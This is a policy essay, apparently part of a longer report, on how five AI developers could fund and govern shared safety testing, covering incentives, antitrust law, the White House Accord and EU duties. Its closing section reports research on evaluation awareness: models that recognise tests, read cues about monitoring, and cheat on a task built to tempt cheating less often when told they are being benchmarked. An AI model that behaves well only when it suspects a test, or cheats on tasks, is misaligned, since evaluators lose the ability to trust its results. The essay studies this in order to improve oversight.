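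Researchers already compare scores on published questions with scores on new questions written to match them. The five-developer body would also commit in advance to acting on the result.

The body now knows that 20 runs can be too many, but it doesn't know when the set stopped being reliable, so in the next cycle it will check after 10 runs. Every check uses up sealed items, so the body has to decide how many to open. The table shows how strong the evidence for the same 12-point gap would be with different numbers of items.

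| Fresh items | Cost of replacing them | Standard error | 12-point gap in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | $500,000 | 5.0 points | 2.4 |
| 200 | $1 million | 3.8 points | 3.2 |
| 400 | $2 million | 3.0 points | 4.0 |

The body could detect a gap of this size with 200 items, at half the price. It would still miss moderate wear, because even with 400 items a gap of 8 points would fall short of three standard errors. If the council wanted to catch smaller gaps, it would have to pay for more items or accept more false alarms.

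## Would competing developers take part, and does the law allow it?

The testing body described above needs money, test items and model access from five competing developers. Each has a reason to leave the contributions to the other four, even if it wants shared testing to exist. If all five were willing to take part, they could still run into competition law, which limits what rivals may agree on.

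### A contribution game

Suppose each of the five developers can contribute to shared testing at a cost of $10 million, and each contribution is worth $4 million to every developer, including the one that makes it. These figures are invented.

A developer gives up 10 to make a contribution, which creates 20 in value shared equally among the five developers. The group gains from every contribution, but the contributor gets back only 4 and so loses 6, whatever the others do. If all five contribute, each gains 10. If one withholds while the others contribute, it gains 16 and they gain 6 each. A developer that cares only about its own gain will therefore withhold, and if all five withhold, each gains 0.

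The choice changes if the group can shut non-contributors out of the benefits.

| Other developers contributing | Gain from contributing | Gain from withholding, without exclusion | Gain from withholding, with exclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −6 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | −2 | 4 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 8 | 0 |
| 3 | 6 | 12 | 0 |
| 4 | 10 | 16 | 0 |

If developers that don't contribute are excluded, a developer gains from contributing once at least two others do. The first to join would still lose, so all five might wait for someone else. They could solve this with a contract that takes effect only when enough of them have signed. Anthropic has made this kind of conditional offer about slowing development, and it gives up little unless its rivals accept. Felstead, writing in Lawfare in June 2026, quotes Anthropic's statement that it would expect to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably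 did so too.

Partial exclusion can be enough. When the other four developers contribute, a developer that withholds must lose more than 6 of its 16, or 37.5 percent, before contributing becomes the better choice.

Repeating the game can also encourage developers to contribute. Suppose they play every year and all stop contributing for good once anyone withholds. Withholding then gains 16 once, while contributing gains 10 a year. The average total from contributing is 10/(1 − p), where p is the chance that the game continues after each year. This is at least 16 if p is at least 37.5 percent. But this works only if the others notice the withholding. A developer could share its minor incident reports and withhold the serious ones, and METR's pilot let companies leave without public notice. A developer that expects to take a decisive lead this year may also care little about next year's contributions.

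The developers are equal in the game but not in reality. A developer with very good tests of its own might gain only 1 from each rival's contribution. It would then lose 2 even if everyone contributed, so threatening to exclude it would achieve nothing.

### Why exclusion is hard

The testing body could refuse to share unpublished incident reports with a developer that doesn't contribute, or refuse to let that developer advertise a joint test result. It couldn't withhold published methods or open software. It also needs access to the closed models of the developers it might exclude.

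According to the Frontier Model Forum, its member developers choose when outside assessors test their models and how deeply. Assessors have less bargaining power than their scarcity would usually give them, because a developer can often test its own model and, where no law requires an outside test, release it without one. An evaluator that specialises in frontier models has only a handful of developers to work with, and if it loses one, it loses both data and a basis for comparison.

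Exclusion can also defeat the purpose of testing. If the body expelled the developer with the most dangerous model, people would keep using that model, but the body's evaluators could no longer test it.

### What else could make cooperation pay

Where exclusion fails, a reward that only contributors receive could work instead. In the game, it would have to be worth more than 6.

Businesses that buy AI could insist on joint test results. They have good reason to do so for faults that would cost them money, such as false answers, but less reason to pay extra to protect strangers. The CBD's nearly empty Cali Fund also suggests that goodwill alone is a weak reason to pay. Some customers mainly want faster progress. In September 2026, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google over an alleged agreement to slow development, which they argued would make their subscriptions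 less valuable (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). These four plaintiffs don't represent all customers.

An insurer could charge less to developers that join, an approach that has worked elsewhere. American insurers backed the founding of Underwriters Laboratories in 1894 to test electrical goods, because they had to pay for fires caused by faulty ones. But those insurers had many fires to learn from. There is no comparable record of AI catastrophes, so it is hard to know how much a good test result should reduce a premium.

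Governments could buy AI only from developers that take part. Similarly, under the US programme FedRAMP, cloud companies generally need an independent security assessment before federal agencies use their services. Such a requirement gives companies a reason to accept outside scrutiny, but a developer that earns most of its money from private customers could give up the government's business instead.

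Suppose a developer faces a 2 percent chance of being held liable for damages of 1,000, and joining the shared tests would reduce that chance to 1.2 percent. Joining would save it 8 on average, which is enough to make joining worthwhile. If a law capped damages at 500, joining would save only 4, and the developer would withhold again.

The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) treats liability for severe harms as the backstop for other duties in a proposed US framework. Under that framework, the government's evaluator could not block a release, and a developer could go ahead if the evaluator missed its deadline. OpenAI, by contrast, has supported an Illinois bill that would limit liability for catastrophic harm. The conditions for this protection include publishing safety reports and not having acted intentionally or recklessly, according to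 Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm* (2026). A legislature could also make joining shared tests a condition, which would give developers a reason to contribute.

The most direct evidence concerns reputation. Anthropic and OpenAI promised to admit embedded evaluators soon after the attack on Hugging Face, but OpenAI then gave the evaluators less access than it had promised. Bad publicity can push a company to negotiate, but the company still has considerable bargaining power over the terms.

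Of these five, liability seems the most promising in principle because the incentive grows with the possible harm. But a company can't pay more than it owns, and a court may take years to decide who caused the damage.

### What competition law forbids

Competition law (antitrust law in the United States) bars companies from making deals that leave customers with higher prices, worse products or less choice. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, explains how it applies to AI developers in the United States. The main provision is section 1 of the Sherman Act, which prohibits agreements in restraint of trade. A company that decides alone to delay a model doesn't break this rule, because it hasn't made an agreement.

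Courts judge agreements between competitors in two main ways. They treat some, such as price fixing, as illegal *per se*, meaning that the companies can't defend them by pointing to good effects. They judge most others under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. For example, a court would not consider the possible benefits of two bakeries agreeing on the price of bread, but it probably would if they jointly studied how to keep flour free of mould.

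The table applies Felstead's analysis to safety work.

| Form of cooperation | Legal risk | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Common test methods, or testing each other's models | Low | Each developer still decides what to sell and when |
| Sharing incident reports | Low | The reports needn't contain prices or business plans |
| Giving a rival access to unreleased models | Higher | The rival may learn commercially sensitive information |
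| Exchanging release dates or future prices | High | It can help rivals coordinate without a formal agreement |
| Jointly delaying or limiting models | High | It may count as an agreement to restrict output |
| Agreeing on a minimum price for safer models, or dividing up customers | Very high | Courts normally treat both as illegal *per se* |

Felstead doubts that genuine safety cooperation would usually break the law. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's public models in 2025 without an exemption, which supports this view. But legal uncertainty can discourage even lawful cooperation. According to Just Security, the law is not clear enough for company lawyers to let researchers contact their counterparts at other companies about security problems, and small startups may find a legal review even harder to afford. Developers also have an interest in blaming the law when they don't want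 to cooperate, so their complaints alone don't show how much cooperation the law prevents.

### Pauses, and the testing body's own rules

Felstead examines four ways to pause work on dangerous models, which come from a 2023 proposal by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett. Developers that each pause voluntarily, with no express or implied agreement, face little legal risk. If they sign a contract to pause together, the risk is considerable. In a third version, each developer makes a separate agreement with the same auditor and pauses when any developer's model fails. This may still restrict output, because one company's failure stops another's work, but an independent auditor and objective tests would make it easier to argue for the rule of reason. A government could also require the pause, and developers that obeyed would not violate antitrust law.

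The five-developer testing body is most like the version with a shared auditor, but when one model crosses a danger threshold, only that model's developer has to do more testing. The arrangement is easier to defend because the other four can continue as before.

Some of the body's other rules carry more legal risk. It requires a joint run before each major release, so a shortage of evaluators could delay a product. A faulty test environment could stop joint runs for all five developers and delay all their releases at once. The body could reduce the legal risk by promising a result within, say, three weeks and letting the developer proceed if the body misses that deadline. But this would weaken the test in the same way as the deadline in the proposed US framework.

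The schedule of test runs is sensitive as well, because a developer that learned a rival had booked a test for March could guess when the rival planned to release its model. The body's staff should keep bookings secret from other members and publish the records only after the model is released. Developers that jointly set evaluators' fees might also use their combined buying power to push the fees down, so the body should negotiate the fees itself.

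### The withdrawn guidelines and the proposed safe harbours

From 2000 to 2024, the US Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the two federal agencies that enforce antitrust law, had joint guidelines on how they would judge cooperation between competitors. The guidelines included "safety zones" for cooperation that was very unlikely to do harm, for example where the companies together held no more than 20 percent of the market. A joint research project could also qualify if at least three independent efforts could substitute for it.

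The agencies withdrew the guidelines in December 2024 without replacing them. Felstead thinks the old safety zones would probably not have helped frontier developers. If the five leading companies work together, they are likely to exceed the market limit, and fewer than three comparable efforts may remain outside the group.

Felstead proposes several replacements. The agencies could issue new guidelines with a safe harbour, a set of conditions under which they would not object to AI safety research, or they could at least promise to apply the rule of reason. Congress could extend the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, which already guarantees the rule of reason for many joint research contracts. Companies that notify the agencies under this law can also limit the damages they might owe to the plaintiff's actual loss, instead of the usual three times that loss. Joint test design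 would probably qualify already, but joint pauses probably would not, and Felstead suggests a narrow exception for pauses that are transparent, limited in time and open to review.

Developers could also ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, in which the department says whether it currently intends to challenge a plan. In 2025 Felstead wrote that AI developers seemed not to have tried this, perhaps because the department might decline to answer and leave them more exposed. A favourable letter would not stop the department from changing its mind or private plaintiffs from suing. Requesting one would still be an easy first step for the testing body, because its rules would fit in a single document.

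The agencies began preparing new guidance in February 2026, when they asked for public comments. The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), which favours free markets, asked for safe harbours for cooperation on AI safety and cybersecurity. In July, the agencies were still revising the guidelines, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026).

### The 2026 bill

Senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, proposed a broader solution that month. Their bill, the U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), would exempt two kinds of cooperation from antitrust law. The American Institute of Physics (AIP) bill tracker, *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act of 2026* (2026), lists five Republican and four Democratic cosponsors for the House version.

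The first exemption covers exchanges of information or assistance about serious AI security risks. Assistance includes software, hardware, data and staff, and the permitted purposes include evaluation and testing, so much of a shared testing body's work would qualify. The listed risks include weapons, attacks on critical infrastructure, loss of human control and theft by hostile states. Tests for everyday faults such as sycophancy would mostly fall outside the list and remain subject to ordinary law.

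The second exemption covers agreements to delay or limit AI models if the companies first send the Justice Department a written notice of the risk and the proposed restriction. They would not need the department's approval.

The senators included several safeguards. Companies would have to prove in court that they had acted in good faith and had no other substantial purpose. Recipients of information would need internal controls against using it for anything else. The Attorney General could ask a court to stop an agreement that was likely to increase the risks overall.

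The bill has weaker safeguards for agreements to delay than for shared testing. It sets no time limit on a delay, and the notices would be secret. It explicitly excludes price fixing, market division and boycotts only from the exemption for information and assistance. Felstead's conditions of transparency, a time limit and review would address much of this weakness. The first exemption would be enough for a body that only runs tests.

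### The lawsuit and the regulators

The argument became much more public on 12 September 2026, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for the industry to slow down and asking the government for a "narrow waiver" for some safety conversations. Sam Altman of OpenAI replied that companies didn't need to wait for an exemption. The four subscribers filed their lawsuit six days after Amodei's essay.

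*The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) describes how the plaintiffs built their case from public statements, without leaked emails or confidential witnesses. They present Amodei's request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew they were coordinating, and the decision to go ahead without one as evidence of intent. They don't claim that the safety concerns are fake. The case is about a slowdown rather than shared testing, but lawyers at any company could conclude from it that even asking for permission is risky.

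Officials have also been wary. In *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*, Godoy (2026) reports that FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson, giving his personal opinion, said people should be "deeply suspicious" of companies that want both new regulations and an antitrust exemption. Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk* reports that another senior US official wanted to hear more about the proposed cooperation before judging it. As the headline suggests, Europe's top enforcer thought competition itself reduces risk.

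In the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (November 2026), most of the antitrust specialists on the panel opposed a formal exemption but thought guidance would be useful. Miller likewise argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law leaves developers more room to coordinate than the debate over a waiver suggests.

The EU has its own exemption for joint research, which it renewed in 2023, but competitors qualify automatically only if their combined market share is no more than 25 percent. Groups with a larger share have to show that their agreement satisfies the general competition rules. Also in 2023, the UK's competition authority published guidance on environmental agreements between competitors, including agreements to protect biodiversity. British fishing companies can use it when they cooperate to protect fish, but AI developers have no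 equally specific guidance on cooperating to test models.

### Could shared testing protect the incumbents?

Opponents of an exemption fear that large developers would use safety to keep out new competitors. Ferguson thought the companies were asking for barriers to protect their position. The Trump administration called their request "moat-digging" (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*), and Hanley and Rao's *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (2026) called it "a ruse". Mandatory testing has raised the same suspicion. When Amodei proposed it in June, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that critics would accuse Anthropic of trying to lock in its dominance.

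Shared testing could have this effect even if nobody intended it. Suppose the fees and staff time for a joint test come to $1 million per release. That is 0.01 percent of revenue for a company with $10 billion in sales, but 20 percent for a startup with $5 million. Established members might also book most of the available evaluators, or choose tests that suit their own models.

The testing body could charge small companies less and require joint tests only for models with dangerous capabilities, whoever makes them. It should also admit any developer that accepts the same terms, partly because a group that shuts out a rival may be organising an illegal boycott. The body can deny benefits to a developer that refuses to contribute, but turning away a newcomer that was willing to pay would be much harder to defend.

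Collusion is a separate danger. One member of the Chamber's panel pointed to a long history of industries setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another cited the Supreme Court's 1978 decision against the National Society of Professional Engineers. The society had banned competitive bidding on the grounds that low prices would lead to unsafe buildings, and the Court rejected the argument that competition itself was dangerous.

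Rivals can also cooperate to provide less safety. In 1969 the US Justice Department accused the large American carmakers of using a joint research programme on pollution controls to delay installing them. The companies settled without admitting wrongdoing. AI developers could do something similar by agreeing on easy tests, which would save all of them money and let each claim to have met the common standard.

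The five-developer design offers some protection because developers hold only a third of the council's seats and outside evaluators choose the methods. The body could also bar members from promising to run only the shared tests. Each developer would then stay free to test its models more strictly than its rivals and to tell customers so.

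## Are principles enough without binding rules?

The CBD's Decision V/6 leaves much to the judgement of the governments that apply it. "Give evaluators adequate time" would be a principle in the same style, because somebody has to decide in each case how much time is adequate. A rule would set a fixed period, such as 20 working days, so that anyone could check whether evaluators had been given it.

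Suppose one developer gives evaluators 12 working days to test a small update, and they finish early. Another gives them 20 days to test a new agent whose tasks take a month to run. Only the second developer meets the rule on minimum testing time, although only the first gave evaluators adequate time. The principle of adequate time gives the better answer in both cases, but only if someone other than the developer decides what "adequate" means.

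Precision is a separate matter from legal force. A vague duty can be binding, and a precise request can be voluntary.

| | Voluntary | Binding |
|---|---|---|
| Vague | The CBD's twelve principles | The EU's duty to evaluate models by state-of-the-art methods |
| Precise | A US request for 30 days' early access to new models | California's 15-day deadline for reporting critical safety incidents |

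The US request comes from an executive order of June 2026. According to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026), the order encourages developers to give the government and some operators of critical infrastructure access to advanced models 30 days before release. Earlier drafts had set 90 days. A developer that gave three days' access would clearly fall short of the request but would not break the law. In California, a large frontier developer that misses the reporting deadline risks a penalty of up to $1 million.

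### When principles work better than rules

Principles last longer than detailed rules when the subject changes quickly. If a 2023 law had required developers to test chatbots' answers for dangerous instructions, a developer could have obeyed it while its agents broke into other companies' systems. A duty to test for serious foreseeable harm would have covered the agents too. But principles can also go out of date. Duball reports that Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the US House of Representatives, considered both the AI principles and the proposed laws in an earlier House report "rendered obsolete", partly by advances in the technology.

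*From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung et al., 2024) compares specific rules with broad principles for regulating frontier AI. Rules give developers more certainty and are easier to enforce, but they can become outdated and encourage box-ticking. Principles adapt better and suit a regulator that doesn't yet know which behaviour would best serve its aim. The paper recommends starting mainly with principles and adding rules over time.

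Schuett and colleagues want governments to make the principles mandatory, have regulators and third parties closely monitor developers' compliance, and urgently build regulators' capacity. They assume that developers' incentives differ from the public interest, and that regulators are better at judging a company's practices than at writing detailed rules for them. A government that adopted the principles without the oversight would omit the part of the proposal that addresses those incentives.

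The legal economist Louis Kaplow offered another test for when to use rules in *Rules Versus Standards* (1992). A rule takes more effort to write, because someone has to work out the answer in advance, while a vague standard takes more effort each time people apply it. Rules therefore make most sense for questions that come up often. Every developer has to decide how much access to give evaluators at every major release, so a rule setting a minimum is worth writing. How to test a capability that no model had last year is a new question each time, so a standard suits it better.

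Vague principles also make it easy to agree without changing anything. Garrido-Merchán cites a study that found that 84 sets of AI ethics guidelines converged on five principles, and a reply by the philosopher Brent Mittelstadt that principles alone can't guarantee ethical AI. Mittelstadt argued that medicine can rely on ethical principles because doctors share an aim, owe duties to their patients, and belong to a profession that can hold them to account. These conditions are much weaker in AI development.

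### The Financial Services Authority

Britain's Financial Services Authority regulated banks and insurers partly through eleven broad principles, such as treating customers fairly and keeping adequate financial resources. Unlike the parties to the CBD, it could demand information and impose fines.

The best-known failure under this system was Northern Rock, a bank that financed long-term mortgages largely by borrowing in short-term markets. When those markets froze in 2007, customers queued to withdraw their savings. The FSA's own auditors later found that supervisors had not required the bank to follow a programme for reducing its risks, and had let the interval between full reviews grow to three years. In 2009 Hector Sants, the FSA's chief executive, concluded that "a principles-based approach does not work with individuals who have no principles".

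That explanation is too simple. The FSA also had thousands of pages of detailed rules, and companies under more rule-based systems failed too. The American bank Lehman Brothers used the details of an accounting rule to record some short-term loans as sales, which temporarily removed about $50 billion from its balance sheet in 2008. Northern Rock is stronger evidence against weak supervision than against principles, because a supervisor who visits rarely will miss breaches of both rules and principles.

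The FSA's principles also had a major success. British banks had sold loan insurance to millions of people, many of whom could never have claimed on it. In 2010 the FSA told banks to judge complaints about past sales against its principles as well as its detailed rules. The banks argued in court that they could not owe compensation for breaching a principle where specific rules already covered the sale, but they lost in 2011. They eventually paid customers more than £38 billion. Without the principles, banks could have defended many unfair sales by pointing to gaps in the rules.

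*Forms and Paradoxes of Principles-Based Regulation* (2008), by the legal scholar Julia Black, describes some of the difficulties. Black distinguishes between putting principles in a rulebook and regulating by them, since a regulator can do either without the other. Principles need a credible threat of enforcement, but companies punished for reasonable interpretations will ask for detailed rules to protect themselves. The method also depends on trust between the regulator and the companies, which is scarce when people most want regulation.

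An AI evaluator would face the same difficulty over "adequate time". If it never objects, developers will offer less time each year. If it condemns a developer for giving 15 days without any earlier warning that 15 was too few, the developer will reasonably demand a fixed minimum. Publishing past decisions with reasons would help developers learn what the principle means before they have to apply it.

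### Ostrom's eight principles and the CBD's twelve

Elinor Ostrom's design principles are mostly about how users make rules and hold one another to them. Ostrom derived them in *Governing the Commons* (1990) from fisheries, forests, pastures and irrigation systems that people had managed together, in some cases for centuries. In 2010, Michael Cox and colleagues reviewed 91 later studies and found the principles well supported. The wording in the table is simplified from Garrido-Merchán's.

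| Ostrom's principle | Closest part of the CBD's approach | How well it matches |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The resource and its users have clear boundaries | People define the ecosystem's boundaries together (Principle 7) | Resource only |
| 2. Rules on use fit local conditions and what users must contribute | Local management, incentives and benefit-sharing (Principles 2 and 4, and the guidance) | Partly |
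| 3. Most people affected by the rules can help change them | Societal choice and wide participation (Principles 1 and 12) | Well |
| 4. Monitors check the resource and its users, and answer to the users | Monitoring for adaptive management (Principle 9) | Resource only |
| 5. Penalties rise with the seriousness of the offence | None | Not at all |
| 6. Users can settle disputes quickly and cheaply | Guidance on common property mentions resolving conflicts | Partly |
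| 7. Governments accept users' right to organise | Decentralised management (Principle 2) | Partly |
| 8. Large systems have several layers of organisation | Appropriate levels and scales (Principles 2 and 7) | Well |

The CBD's list is strong on aims, knowledge and scale, but it lacks graduated sanctions and only partly provides for defined users and accountable monitors. The parties asked managers to draw boundaries and monitor results. A manager could do both for a lake, by mapping it and counting its fish, without deciding who may fish there or checking what each boat catches.

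The parties to the CBD had some reason to leave out binding rules, because they were advising governments that already had police and courts. The Tanzanian villages that followed similar ideas had patrols and district bylaws. Five AI developers that agreed to share secret test items would have no such enforcement unless they wrote it into their contract or a government supplied it.

Ostrom's cases show how little effort monitoring can take. In Alanya, Turkey, fishers drew lots for fishing spots and moved to the next spot each day. Anyone who found another boat in their spot had good reason to complain, so the fishers hardly needed inspectors. AI developers can't watch one another this way because they can't see a rival saving test questions on its own servers. A testing body would have to pay for monitors, who should answer to the whole council so that no single developer can dismiss them.

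Penalties in long-lasting commons often start small. In some Japanese villages, someone who committed a minor offence on common land might owe the patrol some sake, while the worst offenders risked banishment. A light first penalty allows for honest mistakes and keeps the offender in the group.

Harré (2025), in *From Firms to Computation*, treats Ostrom's principles as ways to change the payoffs in a game, though for companies that use AI rather than for shared testing. In the contribution game between five developers, a developer gained $6 million a year by withholding its contribution, whatever the others did. Suppose the testing body changes this payoff by fining the developer $2 million the first time monitors catch it, $8 million the second time and $20 million the third. The table shows the average result for a developer that withholds for three years, which saves it $18 million before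 fines.

| Chance that monitors catch it each year | Average fines | Net gain from withholding |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | $8.25 million | $9.75 million |
| 80% | $19.4 million | −$1.4 million |
| 100% | $30 million | −$12 million |

With the same fines, withholding pays well if monitors notice it half the time and loses money if they notice it four times in five. A developer that withholds once and then contributes pays at most $2 million. The body could make up for poor monitoring with much larger fines, but developers would be less willing to join, and a false accusation would cost them more.

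Ostrom's list is also incomplete, because it deals mainly with people who use a resource and little with outsiders whom their use might harm. Five developers could follow Ostrom's list by defining their membership, monitoring one another and punishing cheats, all to protect a set of easy tests. The CBD's principles on societal choice and neighbouring ecosystems would at least give outsiders grounds to object, so a testing body needs both lists.

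### The White House Accord

US policy towards frontier developers rests on a voluntary agreement that recently became more precise. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX's xAI signed the two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers. Companies should have internal controls on their models, an internal team that checks those controls, an outside auditor or evaluator that assesses whether the controls work, and an independent board committee that oversees all this and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

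In December the companies agreed on dates, which Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists.

| Date | Commitment | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | The team's size and powers |
| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor | What the auditor can see, and when it must finish |
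| 31 December 2026 | Announce a roadmap for technical safety controls | How demanding the controls will be |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls | What the minimum is |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance | Whether the meeting takes place |

The deadlines are binding, but most of what the companies must do by then is still set out only as principles. A company could hire an auditor on 31 December, show it very little, and still meet the deadline. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes a White House statement that describes the standards as "minimum internal standards", so six companies could each adopt a different minimum.

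The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards and best practices, which could become a basis for shared testing. But the officials announced no way to enforce the Accord, which Trump called "morally binding". By Ostrom's standards, the Accord has named members and promises monitors, but each company hires its own monitors and there are no sanctions.

Opinions differ on how much this matters. Writing for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) welcomes the commitment in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* as a step towards a standard for self-regulation, but notes that other questions remain unanswered. Wheeler (2026) objects in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough* that companies remain free to define the scope and scale of their own oversight. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) add in *Trump says top tech firms have signed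 accord to 'self-police' AI development* that the companies were already taking some of these steps or had promised to.

The dates are still an improvement, because by February anyone can ask each company whom it hired and what standards it adopted. The signatories also accepted in the text that it may make sense to turn the steps into law over time. If Congress did so with the present wording, companies would have to hire an auditor, but the audit would not have to be any more thorough.

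### Evaluation duties in the EU

The EU's AI Act already requires developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to evaluate those models, assess and reduce the risks, and report serious incidents to the EU AI Office. These binding duties took effect in August 2025. A year later the European Commission gained the power to fine developers that break them, up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

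For a company with $10 billion in turnover, the maximum fine is $300 million. If the company could save $6 million by neglecting its evaluations, a chance of just over 2 percent of paying the maximum would make the expected fine larger than the savings. The Commission can also impose smaller fines, and it has had the power to impose fines for only four months, so it is not yet clear how it will use that power.

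The duty to evaluate is vague. Developers must use standardised protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art, and must do adversarial testing. A code of practice published in July 2025 fills in much of the detail. Developers can sign the code and use it to show that they comply with the Act, or show compliance another way. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, but Meta refused.

The code is most precise about incidents. Signatories have two days to make a first report of a serious disruption to critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, and ten days for a death. The code is more flexible about testing. It says evaluators should have adequate time, and gives at least 20 business days as an example of what is adequate in most cases. This adds a number to the principle, and a developer would need a good reason to allow less time.

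Signatories should also use independent outside evaluators unless their model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or they search early and can't find anyone qualified. The second exception is realistic, since there are few qualified evaluators. But it also makes the duty weakest when evaluators are scarcest, and a developer that never helps to train or fund them could keep relying on this exception.

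### Fixed duties, flexible tests

A mixed design would set binding rules for access, publication and incident reports, and use principles to guide the choice of tests. Rules work for the first three because the same questions come up at every release, outsiders can check the answers, and developers often have a reason to provide less access and information. The choice of tests is better left to principles because models change quickly, and a developer that knew exactly which tests to expect could train its model to pass them.

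For the five-developer testing body, the terms might look like this. The numbers are starting points for the council to revise.

| Subject | Fixed duty | Left to judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Access | At least 20 working days with the most capable model in internal use | More time or deeper access for riskier models |
| Publication | A public report within 60 days that notes every redaction and any withdrawal | What the findings mean |
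| Incidents | A first report within five days, or sooner if the law requires | How far to investigate |
| Tests | Evaluators choose, and the developer has no veto | Which methods and test items to use |

*Frontier AI Auditing* supports a similar division. It proposes a standard audit process in which auditors can choose their methods and adjust the scope as problems emerge. The public might read a redacted report, while the company's board, and sometimes a regulator, would receive the full one.

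They also propose four levels of assurance, which show how a rule can become stricter without a complete rewrite. The first matches the best current practice, and the second requires more non-public information and less reliance on the company's word. At the fourth, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company, but nobody yet knows how to do that. A government could require the first level of all frontier developers and the second of the most advanced, then raise both as methods improve.

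One drawback of fixed duties is that a minimum easily becomes the most that anyone offers. A developer that used to give evaluators 30 days might cut this to 20 once the rule made 20 acceptable. The number could also become outdated if automated tests take only three days or agents' tasks take three months. The council should therefore review it every year, and sooner if, for example, evaluators report running out of time in a quarter of cases.

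Evaluators also need oversight, since a developer could meet every duty and still get a careless or friendly assessment. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the PCAOB, which oversees the auditors of US public companies. The new body could revoke an auditor's accreditation, and the government would approve its standards.

The testing body could first warn a developer that breaks the rules privately, then issue a public notice, then take fines from a deposit that each member pays on joining. An independent panel would hear appeals, so that rivals would not be punishing one another. The last step should be referral to a regulator rather than expulsion, because expulsion would end the body's access to the developer's models.

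None of these penalties apply to a developer that never joins. When AI companies proposed common standards to the G7 governments in 2026, Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) advised the governments to accept, provided officials and civil society took part and the resulting standards were enforceable. Shared testing could follow the same course. Developers and evaluators would work out the duties together, and legislators would then apply those on access, publication and incidents to every frontier developer, whether or not it had joined.

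## Where does the analogy fail?

Fines and fixed deadlines could make developers follow the ecosystem approach more closely, but that would do little good if its advice didn't suit AI testing. Most differences between AI models and lakes are harmless. A difference causes trouble only when the reasoning behind one of the principles relies on something that is true of lakes but not of AI models.

### The model may react to the test

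Adaptive management depends on feedback. A fishery manager acts, counts the fish, and learns which belief about them was right. Fish may swim away from a survey boat, but they don't infer the survey's purpose and change their behaviour in response, as an AI model might during an evaluation.

The analogy fails because AI models, unlike ecosystems, can increasingly tell when they are being evaluated. In December 2026, UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reported that several of the properties that make models possible to oversee are weakening. The institute had tested a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2, and a Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), says that in 96 percent of runs the model considered whether it might be in an alignment evaluation. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluator was reading its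 chain of thought. Constantin (2026), in *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*, describes similar findings for the Chinese models Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro.

A model can consider that it might be in a test without believing that it is. The danger is a model that can tell tests from real use and behaves well only in tests. A model that suspected a test everywhere, including in real use, would have no reason to behave better in one setting than another.

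A hypothetical example shows how this affects feedback. Suppose evaluators start with even odds on two hypotheses. Under the first, a model always behaves well. Under the second, it misbehaves in half of the runs in which it doesn't suspect a test, and never misbehaves when it suspects one. The table shows how many consecutive clean runs the evaluators need before the odds reach 32 to 1 in favour of the first hypothesis, a probability of about 97 percent.

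| Share of runs in which the model suspects a test | Chance of a clean run under the second hypothesis | Clean runs needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 5 |
| 80% | 90% | 33 |
| 96% | 98% | 172 |
| 100% | 100% | No number is enough |

The third row is a pessimistic reading of UK AISI's figure because it assumes that the model hides its faults whenever it considers that it might be in a test.

Evidence is mixed on whether models behave differently when they suspect they are being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) describes a small experiment and calls it very tentative. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34 percent of runs on a task built to tempt models into cheating. The rate fell to 7 percent when the prompt began with a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour. For Fable 5.1, the rate fell only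 from 57 to 53 percent.

*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026), from OpenAI, offers the best reply. It compared how six models handled warnings and restrictions in safety tests and in similar situations in real use. All six did worse in the tests, the opposite of what one would expect if models behaved better when they recognised a test. Telling a model that it was being tested made no significant difference, but telling it the test's purpose did, and the correct purpose and a false one moved the results in opposite directions. These findings may not conflict with peralice's experiment, because the extra line there also hinted at what the benchmark measured.

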